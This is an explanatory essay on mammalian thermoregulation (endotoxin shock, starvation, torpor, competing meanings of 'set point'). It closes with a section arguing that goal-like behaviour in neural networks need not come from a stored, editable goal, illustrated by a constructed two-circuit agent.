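A much larger dose of endotoxin causes shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and body temperature often falls with it. Romanovsky and colleagues (1996) studied this in four experiments on 72 rats with implanted instruments. They first looked for a dose that would cool the animals without killing most of them:

| Endotoxin, mg per kg | Effect on body temperature | Deaths |
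|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Not reported |
| 0.05 | Fever in two phases | None |
| 0.5 | Hypothermia in two phases | 42% |
| 5 | Rapid fall | 100% |

The remaining experiments used 0.5 mg per kg. In the second, blood pressure and body temperature fell together. Both reached their lowest point after about an hour and a half, when blood pressure was down by 34 mmHg and body temperature by 0.8 °C.

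In the third experiment, the researchers measured thresholds in restrained rats in air at 26 °C by recording hypothalamic temperature, oxygen consumption and tail skin temperature. The threshold hypothalamic temperature for heat production fell from 37.9 ± 0.3 to 36.0 ± 0.3 °C. If a single set point had fallen, the threshold for widening the tail vessels should have fallen by the same 1.9 °C. According to Romanovsky, it fell by a few tenths of a degree or not at all.

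In the fourth experiment, the rats could move freely along a floor that ranged from 18 to 33 °C. Healthy rats chose places at 28–30 °C, while rats in shock chose places below 25 °C throughout the shock. Their body temperature fell to 36.2 °C, close to the new threshold for heat production.

The restrained rats cooled much less than that, although their threshold had fallen by almost 2 °C. As in the example of the imaginary adult, the effect of a threshold shift depends on the surroundings, because a lower threshold for heat production allows body temperature to fall only if the surroundings cool the body.

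This also explains a result that Garami and colleagues describe. A dose of 10 micrograms per kg gave rats a fever in neutral surroundings, but in a cool room the same dose first lowered their temperature and raised it only later. If the dose had raised a set point, the rats should have warmed in both rooms, and if it had lowered one, they should not have developed a fever in either. Hammel's suggestion that cold skin raises the set point fits these results even less well, since it predicts a higher temperature in the cool room.

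Garami and colleagues cite an experiment showing that rats in shock can still produce heat. A drug that directly stimulates brown fat raised the rats' metabolic rate after a shock-inducing dose of endotoxin. This is evidence against the idea that the change reflects damage rather than regulation, such as an inability to make heat, perhaps because the tissues receive too little oxygen.

### The competing demand for blood pressure

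Critics of such evidence, among whom Romanovsky lists Caputa and Cabanac (2006, *Adjustable set point*), point out that a thermoeffector may also serve other functions. In shock, the body needs narrow skin vessels to maintain blood pressure. The tail vessels may therefore stay narrow for that reason, whether or not the thermoregulatory system would otherwise have widened them.

Romanovsky replies that this explains what the narrow vessels are for but doesn't address whether the thresholds of different thermoeffectors can change independently. Whatever the vessels' purpose, in shock one threshold fell by almost 2 °C and the other hardly moved.

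The reply rules out one version of the unified controller, in which a set point and fixed dead bands determine when every response begins. Whatever the cause, that controller cannot lower one threshold by 1.9 °C while leaving another unchanged.

But the objection can also be about mechanism. Suppose the set point did fall by 1.9 °C, and the controller signalled the tail vessels to widen at a correspondingly lower temperature. If a blood pressure reflex also signalled them to stay narrow, tail temperature would reflect both signals, and an investigator could not infer the set point from it. The other results fit this account, since heat production and choice of surroundings both changed as a lower set point would predict. Only the vessels, which also help regulate blood pressure, did not. Romanovsky's reply does not address this possibility.

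The account requires a coincidence, because the tail vessels still opened at close to their usual threshold. The blood pressure reflex would have had to raise that threshold by nearly as much as the falling set point lowered it. Garami and colleagues add that in warmer surroundings, shock-inducing doses consistently make the tail vessels widen for a while, so the reflex does not always hold them shut. But they attribute this widening to substances that inflammation releases into the blood, such as histamine and nitric oxide. Tail temperature in shock is therefore a poor guide to the brain's commands, which weakens both the case for separate thresholds and the objection to it.

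An experimenter could test the objection by restoring blood pressure in shocked rats and measuring the thresholds again. If the reflex had been masking a lower set point, the tail vessels should now open almost 2 °C below their usual threshold. If the thresholds had really separated, the tail's threshold should stay about where it was.

Starvation can also separate thresholds. In *Autonomic and behavioural thermoregulation in starved rats*, Sakurada, Shido and colleagues deprived rats of food for three days and then changed their core temperature with a thermode inside a vein. Starvation significantly lowered the threshold for heat production but did not affect the threshold for widening the tail vessels. Below this lower threshold, the starved rats increased their heat production more steeply than fed ones, which means that starvation also raised the gain of this thermoeffector.

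| Condition | Animal | Threshold for heat production | Threshold for skin vasodilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fever | Rabbit | Rises | Rises about equally |
| Late fever | Rabbit | Falls | Stays raised |
| Endotoxin shock | Rat | Falls by 1.9 °C | Falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all |
| Three days without food | Rat | Falls | No change |

In starvation, the need to save energy may take over control of heat production, just as the need to maintain blood pressure takes over control of the skin vessels in shock. A defender of the set point could offer this physiologically reasonable explanation, and the model of separate loops allows for it too. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* describes thermoregulation as "meshing" with the loops of other systems. But if a different outside demand can shift the threshold for each response independently, the set point no longer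 determines when the responses start.

### Daily rhythm

Core temperature also rises and falls over the day in most mammals and birds. Mitchell and colleagues put the daily range at close to 3 °C in birds and smaller mammals, more than in large mammals. A set point that moves with the time of day would cause this rhythm, but so might the extra heat an active animal produces, since proportional control lets body temperature rise with the heat load.

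In the constructed example, with air at 21 °C, an extra 40 W of heat from activity raises the person's temperature by a third of a degree. To raise it by a full degree, to 38 °C, the person would have to produce an extra 375 W continuously, while losing 280 W by sweating. A shift in thresholds could produce the same rise with very little extra heat and hardly any sweat.

Sweating and skin blood flow therefore help to distinguish the two causes, as they do for Imeri's patient and runner. If body temperature rises because the animal is making more heat, its heat defences should become more active. If the thresholds have moved instead, heat loss should fall while the body warms and increase again when it cools at the end of the day.

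A daily shift in thresholds would resemble a mild fever but may work differently. Garami and colleagues report that in rodents, neurons in the locus coeruleus and the paraventricular nucleus seem to help endotoxin or prostaglandin E2 increase heat production, but do not seem to contribute to the normal rise in temperature at night, when rodents are active, or to heat production in the cold. If fever, the nightly rise and the response to cold all came from an error in one controller, they should all use the same pathway from it to brown fat, but the pathway seems to depend on the cause.

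To compare the daily rhythm with fever properly, researchers would have to measure the thresholds of several thermoeffectors in the same animals at different hours, with skin temperature and activity held constant. If a single set point moved, all the thresholds would shift by the same number of degrees at each hour. Separate loops could have rhythms that differ in size or peak at different times.

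### Torpor

Some mammals save energy when food is scarce by entering torpor, a state in which metabolism and body temperature fall steeply. Daily torpor lasts minutes to hours, while a bout of hibernation lasts days or weeks. A torpid mouse may be only about 2 °C warmer than the air, so it appears to have stopped regulating its temperature.

According to *Turn it off and on again*, a review of torpor, temperature regulation continues in an altered form during torpor. Torpid mice still defend a minimum body temperature of 16–19 °C, and they cool more slowly than animals chilled physically or with drugs. The review distinguishes three ways a torpid animal could become cold: it could lose heat to its surroundings more easily, or its target temperature (if it has one) or the gain of its responses could fall.

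Sunagawa and Takahashi (2016), in *Hypometabolism during Daily Torpor in Mice*, separated the last two. They made mice fast at several air temperatures, detected torpor with a statistical estimate of each animal's normal metabolism, and fitted a proportional relation of the form

heat production = H (Tᵣ − T)

H is the gain, or sensitivity, and Tᵣ is the "theoretical set point". During torpor, H fell by 91.5% but Tᵣ fell by only 3.79 °C. Like the 45.4 °C in Werner's equation for rabbit ears, Tᵣ fixes the position of a fitted line. It need not correspond to any signal in the brain.

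A constructed example shows how much the loss of gain matters. Suppose that an imaginary mouse loses G units of heat for each degree by which it is warmer than the air, at temperature Tₐ. Heat production and heat loss are equal when

T = (H Tᵣ + G Tₐ) / (H + G)

Let H be 10, G be 1, Tᵣ be 40 °C and the air be at 15 °C.

| Change | Body temperature |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7 °C |
| Tᵣ falls by 3.79 °C | 34.3 °C |
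| H falls by 91.5% | 26.5 °C |
| Both | 24.7 °C |

Most of the mouse's cooling comes from a weaker response to cold. An observer who assumed that body temperature always stays close to a set point would instead conclude that the set point had fallen by 13 °C.

The balance between the two changes varies with species. Sunagawa and Takahashi write that hibernating animals reduce both, and *Turn it off and on again* gives marmots as an example. It remains unclear whether daily torpor and hibernation use different mechanisms to do so.

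In 2020, two groups reported in *Nature* that activating particular neurons in and around the preoptic area put mice into a torpor-like state. Sinisa Hrvatin and colleagues and Tohru Takahashi and colleagues identified the neurons by signalling molecules the cells make, PACAP in one case and QRFP in the other. Other groups have since caused a similar deep hypothermia by activating preoptic neurons with other markers. Machado, Raffin and colleagues caution in *Prolonged activation of EP3 receptor-expressing preoptic neurons underlies torpor responses* (2023) that most of the markers occur in several populations of preoptic neurons. Activating every cell with one marker may therefore activate several circuits.

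Machado and colleagues attribute torpor responses to prolonged activity in neurons with the EP3 receptor, through which prostaglandin E2 causes fever. Inhibiting EP3 neurons warms the animal, and activating them for a long time cools it. They are the closest thing researchers have found to a control for a set point. Adjusting a set point should change the target temperature and leave the gain alone, whereas in fasting mice the gain changes most. Measuring the gain (H) and the target temperature (Tᵣ) while activating only the EP3 neurons would show whether these cells also change the gain more than the target.

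Even in torpor, it is uncertain how much a single command must control. Ambler, Pickering and Swoap (2026), in *Hot take on a cool topic*, argue that daily torpor in mice needs no "master mediator" that suppresses metabolism in every tissue. They propose that the brain stops the animal moving, cuts heat production, lowers the minimum temperature it defends and reduces the work of the heart. The body then cools, and its chemical reactions slow, lowering metabolism further. Their argument concerns metabolism and does not test temperature control, and the first changes could still share a trigger in the brain. But it shows how a few separate changes can produce a coordinated state of the whole body.

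### A common modulator or a reference signal

Prostaglandin E2 and the torpor neurons each alter the threshold or gain of several thermoeffectors at once, which makes them common modulators. A signal is a reference signal only if a controller compares body temperature with it.

A change in the reference is easy to confuse with a change in the measurement of body temperature because both can shift a threshold. In Hammel's network, the threshold rises when the temperature-insensitive neurons fire faster, which raises the reference, or when the warm-sensitive neurons fire more slowly, as they would if the body were cooler. Prostaglandin E2 slows warm-sensitive neurons, so even in Hammel's network it would act on the measurement. Similarly, an ice pack against a household thermostat makes the house warmer without changing the thermostat's setting.

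Slowing the firing of warm-sensitive neurons also raises the thresholds of effectors that respond only to that rate. An animal could therefore run an ordinary fever without a reference signal in its brain.

Aspirin and similar drugs bring down a fever by blocking prostaglandin production, but a healthy person who takes aspirin still regulates body temperature. Prostaglandin E2 therefore cannot be the reference that a thermostat would need at all times. A permanent reference would be harder to identify by blocking it, because blocking a modulator that was always active could shift the threshold by the same amount. For example, if warm-sensitive neurons fire at 10 + 2 (T − 37) spikes per second and a reference of 10 is subtracted from this, silencing either the reference or such a modulator could lower the threshold from 37 to 32 °C.

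Recordings from single neurons might also fail to show whether the body uses a set point. A neuron that signalled the difference between body temperature and a set point should fire at the same rate at 37 °C in health as at 39 °C in a fever that had raised the set point by 2 °C. But an ordinary warm-sensitive neuron would do the same if prostaglandin had slowed its firing by the right amount.

Comparing how far different thresholds move is a more promising test for a single reference. If the dead bands are fixed, changing a single reference moves all the thresholds equally, whereas a modulator that acts on separate groups of neurons may move them by different amounts. For example, if it slows two groups by 2 spikes per second each, and their firing rates change by 2 and 4 spikes per second per °C, one threshold rises by 1 °C and the other by 0.5 °C. Unequal shifts after graded doses of prostaglandin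 E2 in the preoptic area would be evidence against a single reference.

A stronger test would be to cancel the shift by warming the skin. Suppose that a fever raises every threshold by 0.9 °C. If a unified controller weights skin temperature by 0.1, warming the skin by 9 °C should return every thermoeffector to its earlier activity. With separate loops, skin temperature might have a weight of 0.3 for shivering and 0.1 for sweating, so warming the skin by 3 °C would cancel the shift for shivering, while sweating would still need 9 °C. A single reference signal could not explain why the two effectors needed different amounts of warming.

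## What the dispute over the set point is about

Many physiologists who disagree about the set point accept the same results from clamps, lesions and fever. They disagree partly about how the brain controls temperature and partly about what "set point" should mean.

### Four meanings of one term

Mitchell and colleagues compiled more than forty published definitions of "set point". They consider only eight of them, including their own, consistent with control engineering. Most of the definitions give the term one of four meanings:

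- A neural reference signal. Benzinger had this in mind when he wanted the set point to be something an anatomist could locate.
- The threshold of one thermoeffector. Hammel defined a set point this way in 1965, as the hypothalamic temperature at which a response departs from its resting level.
- The level at which body temperature settles. A 2001 glossary from the International Union of Physiological Sciences defines it as the value that a healthy organism tends to stabilise.
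- An optimal or target temperature. For the biologists Corkery, Bell and Nelson, writing in 2018, it is the body temperature that is ideal for the organism's functioning.

Some authors have changed what they mean by "set point". By 1968 Hammel was using it for a reference signal. Cabanac defined it as a threshold in 1975 and as "the value defended by a regulation" in 2006. Researchers who study lizards and those who study mammals also seldom read each other's work. Of 1,030 papers that cited the main work on lizard set points, only seven also cited Hammel's 1968 review. Hertz, Huey and Stevenson, who popularized "set-point range" among lizard biologists, later regretted using the term.

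The constructed example of a person doing light work shows how the meanings of "set point" differ. The thresholds are 37.1 °C for vasodilation and 37.3 °C for sweating, and body temperature settles at 37.34 °C. The example contains no reference signal, and nothing in it makes any temperature better than another.

Whether the brain contains a reference signal is a question of fact, although a modulator that shifts several thresholds can be hard to distinguish from a reference signal. Thresholds are easier to study because an experimenter can measure them one at a time. Measuring the level at which temperature settles takes only a thermometer and enough time. The existence of such a level is almost trivial, since any body whose heat loss rises with its temperature will settle somewhere. The stronger claim, that the level stays the same under a heat or cold load, is false under proportional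 control.

To test whether a temperature is optimal, researchers need a separate measure of how well the animal does at other temperatures. Different processes in one animal work best at different temperatures, so there may be no single optimum. Mitchell and colleagues think the advantage of a core temperature near 37 °C is unknown. The usual explanation is that enzymes work best at a high and stable temperature. They reply that enzymes have had ample time to evolve to work over a wider range, as they do in the many animals whose body temperature varies.

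Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, offers a different explanation. He assumes that early primates lived at about 25 °C and that each extra degree of body temperature speeds up metabolism by about 8.6%. He then looks for the core temperature at which one more degree would increase the difference between body and air by the same percentage:

(T − 24) / (T − 25) = 1.086

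Marino's equation gives a body temperature of about 36.6 °C when the air is assumed to be at 25 °C. But the result is always 11.6 °C above the assumed air temperature, so air at 20 °C would give 31.6 °C. Marino calls the calculation a plausibility argument. Even if natural selection favoured 37 °C, it could have produced that temperature by adjusting separate thresholds, without any signal in the brain that represents 37 °C.

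### Keeping, replacing or dropping the word

The main positions differ on both the term "set point" and how the brain regulates temperature. The physiologist J. A. Boulant has revised and defended Hammel's network. *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014) criticises the use of engineering terms in physiology more generally.

| Author | What to do with "set point" | View of a central reference signal |
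|---|---|---|
| Romanovsky | Replace it with "balance point" | There is none |
| Werner | Use "threshold" for each effector | Unnecessary |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Keep it for each effector's threshold | Unnecessary, and without evidence |
| Cabanac | Keep it for the whole system | Possible, but not the only source of a set point |
| Boulant | Keep it | Temperature-insensitive neurons may supply it |
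| Ramsay and Woods | Drop it, with related engineering terms | Rejected, along with central controllers |

Romanovsky does not object in principle to calling a threshold a set point, but most biologists and doctors associate the term with a unified controller, so they will still think of one when a writer means something else. He also thinks the term affects research, because people who believe in a set point look for its location in the brain, whereas the term "balance point" directs attention to everything that contributes to heat balance.

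Werner replied that "balance point" can replace only "operating point", the engineers' term for the temperature at which the body settles, and not "set point" in the sense of a threshold. Mitchell and colleagues agree, and accept Werner's "threshold" as another name for what they call a set-point. Romanovsky, Werner, and Mitchell and colleagues therefore describe much the same system. Marino combines their vocabularies, calling thresholds the "set points" of individual effectors and the temperature at which the body settles a "balance point".

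Mitchell and colleagues add that mammals and birds seek thermal equilibrium, in which heat gain equals heat loss, rather than a target temperature. The load error is a good reason not to treat a threshold as a target, since an effector stops working there. But a stone in the sun also reaches equilibrium, so reaching it does not show that an animal seeks it. Each thermoeffector in their model responds to temperature, not to a signal that heat gain and loss are balanced, and equilibrium results from those responses.

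### Where the facts are in dispute

Cabanac defines the set point as the value at which a regulated variable stabilises when nothing outside disturbs it. He says that either an external signal or the system's structure can determine this value. If structure is enough, the water tank with floats and levers has a set point too, and so does any group of separate loops. Romanovsky could agree that these systems settle at a stable value and still prefer another term for it.

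But Cabanac also makes a claim about the mechanism, which is that the organism compares its temperature with the set point it "wants" and that the difference activates the responses. If this means that a single error signal drives every effector, it conflicts with the recordings from rats in which the nerves to the tail and to the muscle spindles responded to different combinations of core and skin temperature.

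Cabanac also argues that, without a set point, fever and its opposite, anapyrexia, would be useless concepts. In anapyrexia, the body defends a lower temperature than usual. Romanovsky answers that physiologists can define both as changes in the balance point. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* defines fever as a raised balance point and anapyrexia as a lowered one.

That answer works only if "balance point" means more than the temperature at which heat gain equals heat loss. Otherwise a marathon runner would count as feverish, even though the runner's thresholds need not have risen. Fever can therefore be defined without a unified set point, but the definition has to include thresholds.

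Boulant's position is closer to his critics' than the label "set-point theory" suggests. In *Role of the preoptic-anterior hypothalamus in thermoregulation and fever*, he says that all thermoregulatory responses have raised "set-point temperatures", in the plural, during fever. Mitchell and colleagues could describe early fever the same way, but the description doesn't fit late fever in rabbits, when the thresholds move apart.

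The factual disagreement is about whether certain neurons supply a constant reference signal. In Boulant's version of Hammel's network, warm-sensitive neurons combine core and skin signals, and temperature-insensitive neurons may provide the reference. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such a signal is not needed and that no evidence for it exists. The signal could exist without being needed, because evolution often produces more than the simplest design requires. To establish that it exists, physiologists would have to show that particular insensitive neurons supply a steady input to the effector pathways, and that changing this input moves the thresholds as the network predicts. Even then, the same neurons could supply different references to different effectors.

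Ramsay and Woods reject the idea of a set point as well as the term. They write that Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon, who founded the study of the body's internal stability, did not believe in a fixed set point. In their account, translators rendered Bernard's *fixité*, by which he meant stability, as "constancy", and Cannon chose "homeostasis" over "homostasis" because he meant similar conditions, not identical ones. Set points, comparators and central controllers came later, from engineering. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, likewise write that cyberneticists narrowed Bernard's and Cannon's broad idea of regulation to negative feedback.

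Ramsay and Woods argue that this narrowing can lead researchers to misread their data. For example, blood glucose falls shortly before a meal. An animal that expects food releases insulin in advance, which limits the much larger rise in glucose after the meal, and the fall could be part of this preparation. A researcher who expects negative feedback may instead interpret the fall as a deficit that makes the animal eat. Woods and Ramsay (2007), in *Homeostasis*, had already argued that organisms use such anticipatory control whenever they can.

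A theory can drop the fixed set point and still keep a central controller. In the theory of allostasis, which Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed in 1988, the defended level of a variable can change with circumstances, but in the theory's original form a command centre in the brain still chooses among responses. Ramsay and Woods want researchers to study the activity of the separate regulatory loops instead of focusing on the level of the variable.

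In 2016 Ramsay and Woods wrote that terms such as "error signal" and "set point" had "misled several generations of scholars". Mitchell and colleagues answer that misuse is no reason to abandon control theory. Both sides accept learned and anticipatory responses, but they still disagree about how much these contribute. In their companion review, Mitchell and colleagues argue that feedback is the main process and always supervises anticipation. Experimenters can test this by giving animals misleading cues about coming heat or cold and measuring how quickly feedback corrects the response.

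Wirtshafter and Davis raised a similar question about body weight in 1977. Geary (2018), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes their paper as a thought experiment about whether a "settling-point" system, with negative feedback but no set point, could explain weight regulation. The distinction between a target that the body defends and a level that merely results from how the system works applies to both weight and temperature.

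### Which temperature the body regulates

Anyone who proposes a set point for body temperature also has to specify which temperature it applies to. In 1927 the physiologist Henry Bazett observed that parts of the body often change temperature in opposite directions, so it is unclear which part's temperature should count as "body temperature". Half a century later, Bligh concluded that it may be impossible to define the regulated temperature.

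The steadiest temperature in the body, usually core temperature, is not necessarily the one being regulated. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an insulated flask in a water bath. A thermostat senses only the bath's temperature and switches a heater on and off to control it. Heat passes so slowly through the flask's wall that the water inside stays steadier than the bath.

A constructed calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the bath swings smoothly by 0.5 °C either side of its average every ten minutes, and the flask has a time constant of 300 minutes. That means it takes 300 minutes to close about 63% of any gap between its temperature and that of the bath. The swing inside the flask is then approximately

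0.5 × 10 / (2π × 300) = 0.003 °C

An observer with two thermometers would find the temperature in the flask almost 200 times steadier. The observer has to interfere with the apparatus to learn which temperature it regulates. Pouring hot water into the flask has almost no effect on the heater, but warming the thermostat's sensor turns the heater off.

An animal's temperature can also be stable for passive reasons. The core temperature of the Antarctic icefish *Chaenocephalus aceratus* varies less than that of large mammals because the fish lives in seawater that stays at a nearly constant temperature below zero. Unlike the icefish and the flask, mammals respond when an experimenter changes their core temperature directly. The clamp experiments on goats are therefore better evidence that the body senses its core temperature than any number of steady readings.

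The skin also drives many responses, and physiologists disagree about whether that makes it part of what the body regulates. Hammel, in 1968, treated core temperature as the only input and let skin temperature move the set point. Many others use the weighted sum of core and skin temperature as the regulated variable. For a single response these descriptions can be the same equation. Suppose sweating begins when

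0.9 × core temperature + 0.1 × skin temperature = 36.7 °C

Rearranging gives a core threshold of 40.78 − 0.111 × skin temperature. Sweating therefore begins at a core temperature of 37.11 °C when the skin is at 33 °C, and at 36.78 °C when the skin is at 36 °C. Physiologists can describe this as either a fixed threshold for a weighted sum or a core threshold that falls as the skin warms, and no measurement of sweating could distinguish the two descriptions.

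The choice does affect which responses count as feedback. In 2007 Romanovsky wrote that the body does not regulate skin temperature, so he called a response to cold skin feedforward. Mitchell and colleagues include the skin in the regulated temperature, so they call the same response fast negative feedback. They use this classification to answer critics who consider feedback too slow to explain how quickly animals respond. Their answer works only for responses that begin after skin temperature has changed, and much of the disagreement about those responses is about terminology.

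Mitchell and colleagues also write that Romanovsky leaves skin temperature out of the regulated variable. That description fits his 2007 review better than it fits *The thermoregulation system and how it works*, where he describes the regulated variable as a temperature distributed through the body, with the core "heavily represented" and the shell "lightly represented". The two sides disagree less on this point than Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

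The weighted sum is also a problem when each effector has its own core and skin weights, because the effectors then don't all respond to the same sum. Mitchell and colleagues use separate weights in their own model, yet they still refer to "the regulated body temperature". In such a model, that phrase can only summarise several related temperatures.

### Heat flow and heat content

Some researchers have proposed that the body regulates heat rather than temperature. Bazett, Houdas and Webb each supported a version in which the input signal is the flow of heat through the tissues. Body temperature stays steady when heat gain equals heat loss, so a controller that matched the two might not need to measure temperature.

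The main objection is that nobody has found a sensor for heat flow in the body. Webb suggested that the temperature difference across the skin could serve instead, since heat flows faster where the difference is larger. Cheung, in *Thermoregulatory control remains controversial*, gives average depths of about 0.15–0.17 mm for cold receptors in human skin and 0.3–0.6 mm for warm receptors. Receptors at these two depths could supply the two temperatures, but the nervous system would still have to subtract one signal from the other, and the two kinds of receptor respond to temperature in different ways.

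A heat-flow controller would also have to be extremely accurate, because nothing would correct a mismatch between heat gain and heat loss, as in Brobeck's comparison with a bank account. A hypothetical 70 kg person needs 3.5 kJ to warm each kilogram by 1 °C. If the controller let heat gain exceed heat loss by only 2 W, the body would store about 173 kJ a day and warm by 0.7 °C. The controller could prevent this drift by adding up the imbalance over time and responding to the total, but that total is the change in the body's heat content, which is a measure of its average temperature if its mass and composition stay constant.

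Cheung describes three current models of human thermoregulation, in one of which the body regulates its heat content and temperature is a by-product. To measure heat content, the nervous system would need sensors throughout the body and would have to weight each tissue by how much heat it stores. The experiments on goats count against such a weighting. The brain contributed about as much as the trunk, although the trunk is far heavier, and the deep tissue of the legs contributed little. The weights may instead reflect where overheating is dangerous or where the sensors are.

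### A set point in effect

Someone can defend the set point without claiming that the body has a reference signal, a central comparator or even a single regulated temperature. Healthy mammals still keep their core temperature within a narrow range and bring it back after a disturbance. If the loops together maintain that range, a defender can say that the system in effect has a set point, however the loops are connected.

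There is a sound mathematical basis for this. During light work, the net heat gain of the person in the constructed example is

120 − 5 (T − 21) − 100 (T − 37.1) − 400 (T − 37.3) = −505 (T − 37.34)

The right-hand side is the equation of a single proportional controller with a set point of 37.34 °C and a gain of 505 W per °C. As long as the same thermoeffectors remain active, the separate loops behave exactly like that controller. If something warms the person to 37.6 °C, under both descriptions the body loses about 133 W more than it gains and cools until it returns to 37.34 °C.

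The set-point description is useful for the intact animal because it predicts the direction of the response to a disturbance and roughly where the temperature will end up. It also works for the early phase of fever, when the effector thresholds rise together. Thinking of a thermostat is accurate enough for a nurse who needs to know whether a shivering patient will become hotter.

The effective set point is less useful when the load changes, because its value changes too. It is 37.00 °C at rest in air at 21 °C, 37.34 °C during light work and 36.27 °C in air at 11 °C, although the loops' thresholds and gains stay the same. Without knowing those thresholds and gains, one has to measure the effective set point again for each condition instead of calculating it.

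The set-point description can also give the wrong explanation when a response becomes less effective. Marino points out that a person in still, humid air may sweat heavily but cool little because the sweat evaporates slowly. Suppose the person in the example produces an extra 200 W and only half of the usual sweat evaporates. Body temperature settles at 37.89 °C instead of 37.65 °C. The effective set point has risen by about a quarter of a degree, as it might in a mild fever. But this person sweats about two-thirds more, whereas a feverish person whose thresholds had risen would at first sweat less.

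A larger problem for the set point arises when only one loop changes. In endotoxin shock, the threshold for heat production in rats fell by almost 2 °C while the threshold for widening the tail vessels hardly moved, so no single number describes both. After preoptic lesions, rats overheated in a fixed environment but chose surroundings at normal temperatures when they could move. An effective set point is a property of the whole system, so it gives no reason to expect one way of defending it to fail while another survives.

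A defender of the single set point could fit these results by adding a separate value for each response. But those values would be the thresholds that Mitchell and colleagues already call set-points, and the single set point would no longer help explain the results.

Two cases from the constructed example reach almost the same effective set point for very different reasons. During light work, body temperature settles at 37.34 °C. In a resting person whose shivering threshold alone has risen to 37.6 °C, it settles at 37.35 °C, with shivering and sweating working against each other. Nobody could tell the two people apart by their temperature, but if a drug blocked only shivering, the worker's temperature would stay at 37.34 °C and the resting person's would fall to 37.00 °C.

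## What this implies for finding a goal inside a neural network

A healthy mammal behaves as if it had a single target temperature, although separate loops can produce that behaviour without one. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically. A trained network may behave as if it were pursuing a goal that no programmer wrote into it. Researchers who want to identify or change that goal may look for it in the weights or in the activations, the values the network computes while it runs.

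### From behaviour to a stored goal

The reasoning behind such a search has three premises:

1. The network acts as if it pursued one goal.
2. Such behaviour needs an internal representation of the goal.
3. Researchers can therefore find that representation and edit it, which changes what the network pursues.

John Wentworth's 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gives an ambitious version of the plan. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Wentworth assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the system, which can work towards any target it is given. Researchers would find this process and the system's own concept of the target they prefer, then connect the two. *looking for goal representations in an rl agent update post* divides a similar project into finding the parts of an agent that hold the goal and changing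 their content. It adds that researchers would have to know how the agent encodes the goal they want it to have.

Wentworth assumes that the network contains a search process, rather than inferring one from behaviour alone. If a network does contain one, body temperature regulation is no objection to the plan. But whether it does has to be checked for each network. *Searching for Goals*, a study inspired by Wentworth's idea, examined a small trained agent and found reflexes that could be partly redirected to other goals, but no long-range reasoning that could be redirected.

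As Satinoff observed, physiologists who searched the brain for an integrator assumed that goal-like behaviour needs an internal representation. The water tank with floats and levers shows that a system can hold a level without representing it, and the recordings from rats suggest that real nervous systems work in a similar way. Romanovsky suggests that decentralised control probably regulates almost every stable variable in the body, including blood pressure. The evidence on body temperature cannot establish so broad a claim, but one clear exception is enough to refute the assumption.

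None of this shows that any particular network lacks a stored goal. A unified controller with suitable dead bands behaves exactly like a set of separate loops, so either could produce the behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a related argument about AI in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They warn that researchers may search a network in vain for a specific goal, because the network need not represent one. Their biological examples are flatworms, bacteria, regenerating tissue and mice, not body temperature. The example and tests below apply the results on thermoregulation to networks, which is a separate inference from the physiology.

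Rajcic and Søgaard also explain why the behaviour is such weak evidence of an internal goal. Many behavioural measures of goals follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that an observer may attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps predict what it does. Such an attribution can be correct whatever the system contains, so the claim that the goal is an internal cause of the behaviour needs separate evidence.

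Their evidence that goals are not represented internally is weaker than this argument. They cite recordings from mice in which neurons tracked progress through a task, but progress towards an outcome is hard to track without some information about where the task ends. They also report that classifiers failed to predict, from the weights of small networks, which of two sorting tasks each network had learned. A classifier can miss information that is present, and networks that only sort data points have no goal-seeking behaviour to explain.

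### An agent on a line

The following example is constructed. An agent moves along a line and has two circuits. One pushes it left when its position is above 12, and the other pushes it right when its position is below 8. Each push is 0.5 for every unit beyond the threshold, and at each step

new position = position + drift − left push + right push

where the drift is an outside disturbance.

Without drift, an agent that starts at 20 moves to 16, 14 and 13, and approaches 12. One that starts at 0 moves to 4, 6 and 7, and approaches 8. If disturbances to the left and right are equally common and equally strong, its average position is 10. Neither circuit contains that number, though an observer might reasonably conclude that the agent's goal is to stay at 10.

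A steady drift of +1 moves the agent right until the left push equals 1. This happens 2 units beyond the threshold, so the agent settles at 14. With a drift of −1, it settles at 6. In both cases the load error is 2 units.

Suppose a researcher finds the circuit that pushes left and moves its threshold from 12 to 15. For comparison, suppose the researcher also studies a different agent, whose two circuits respond when the position is more than 2 units from a shared reference of 10, and moves that reference to 13.

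| Change | Settles with drift +1 | Settles with drift −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, either agent | 14 | 6 |
| One threshold moved from 12 to 15 | 17 | 6 |
| Shared reference moved from 10 to 13 | 17 | 9 |

A researcher who tested only with a drift of +1 would see both agents move from 14 to 17, and it would look as though both edits had changed a goal by 3 units. Testing with a drift of −1 would reveal the difference, because it engages the circuit the researcher did not edit.

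Editing one circuit can also make the circuits work against each other. Suppose a researcher wants the agent to stay near 20 and raises the lower threshold from 8 to 18, unaware of the other circuit. Without drift, the agent now settles at 15, where one circuit pushes it right by 1.5 and the other pushes it left by 1.5. The same conflict occurs when a person's shivering threshold rises above the sweating threshold.

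Researchers can still redirect an agent that has no stored goal. Raising both thresholds by 10 would keep this agent near 20, just as changing a shared reference would. But they would have to find every contributing circuit and change each one by the right amount, whereas the plan to find and edit a goal works only if one change is enough.

The example also illustrates a problem that Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity. They ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, the line agent's goal could be to stay at 10, to stay between 8 and 12, or to avoid the far ends of the line. Its thresholds and gains predict its movements exactly, so none of these descriptions improves the prediction.

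### Theorems about regulators and models

Control theory seems to offer a general argument for internal representations. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove a version that covers all good regulators, but with a different meaning of "model".

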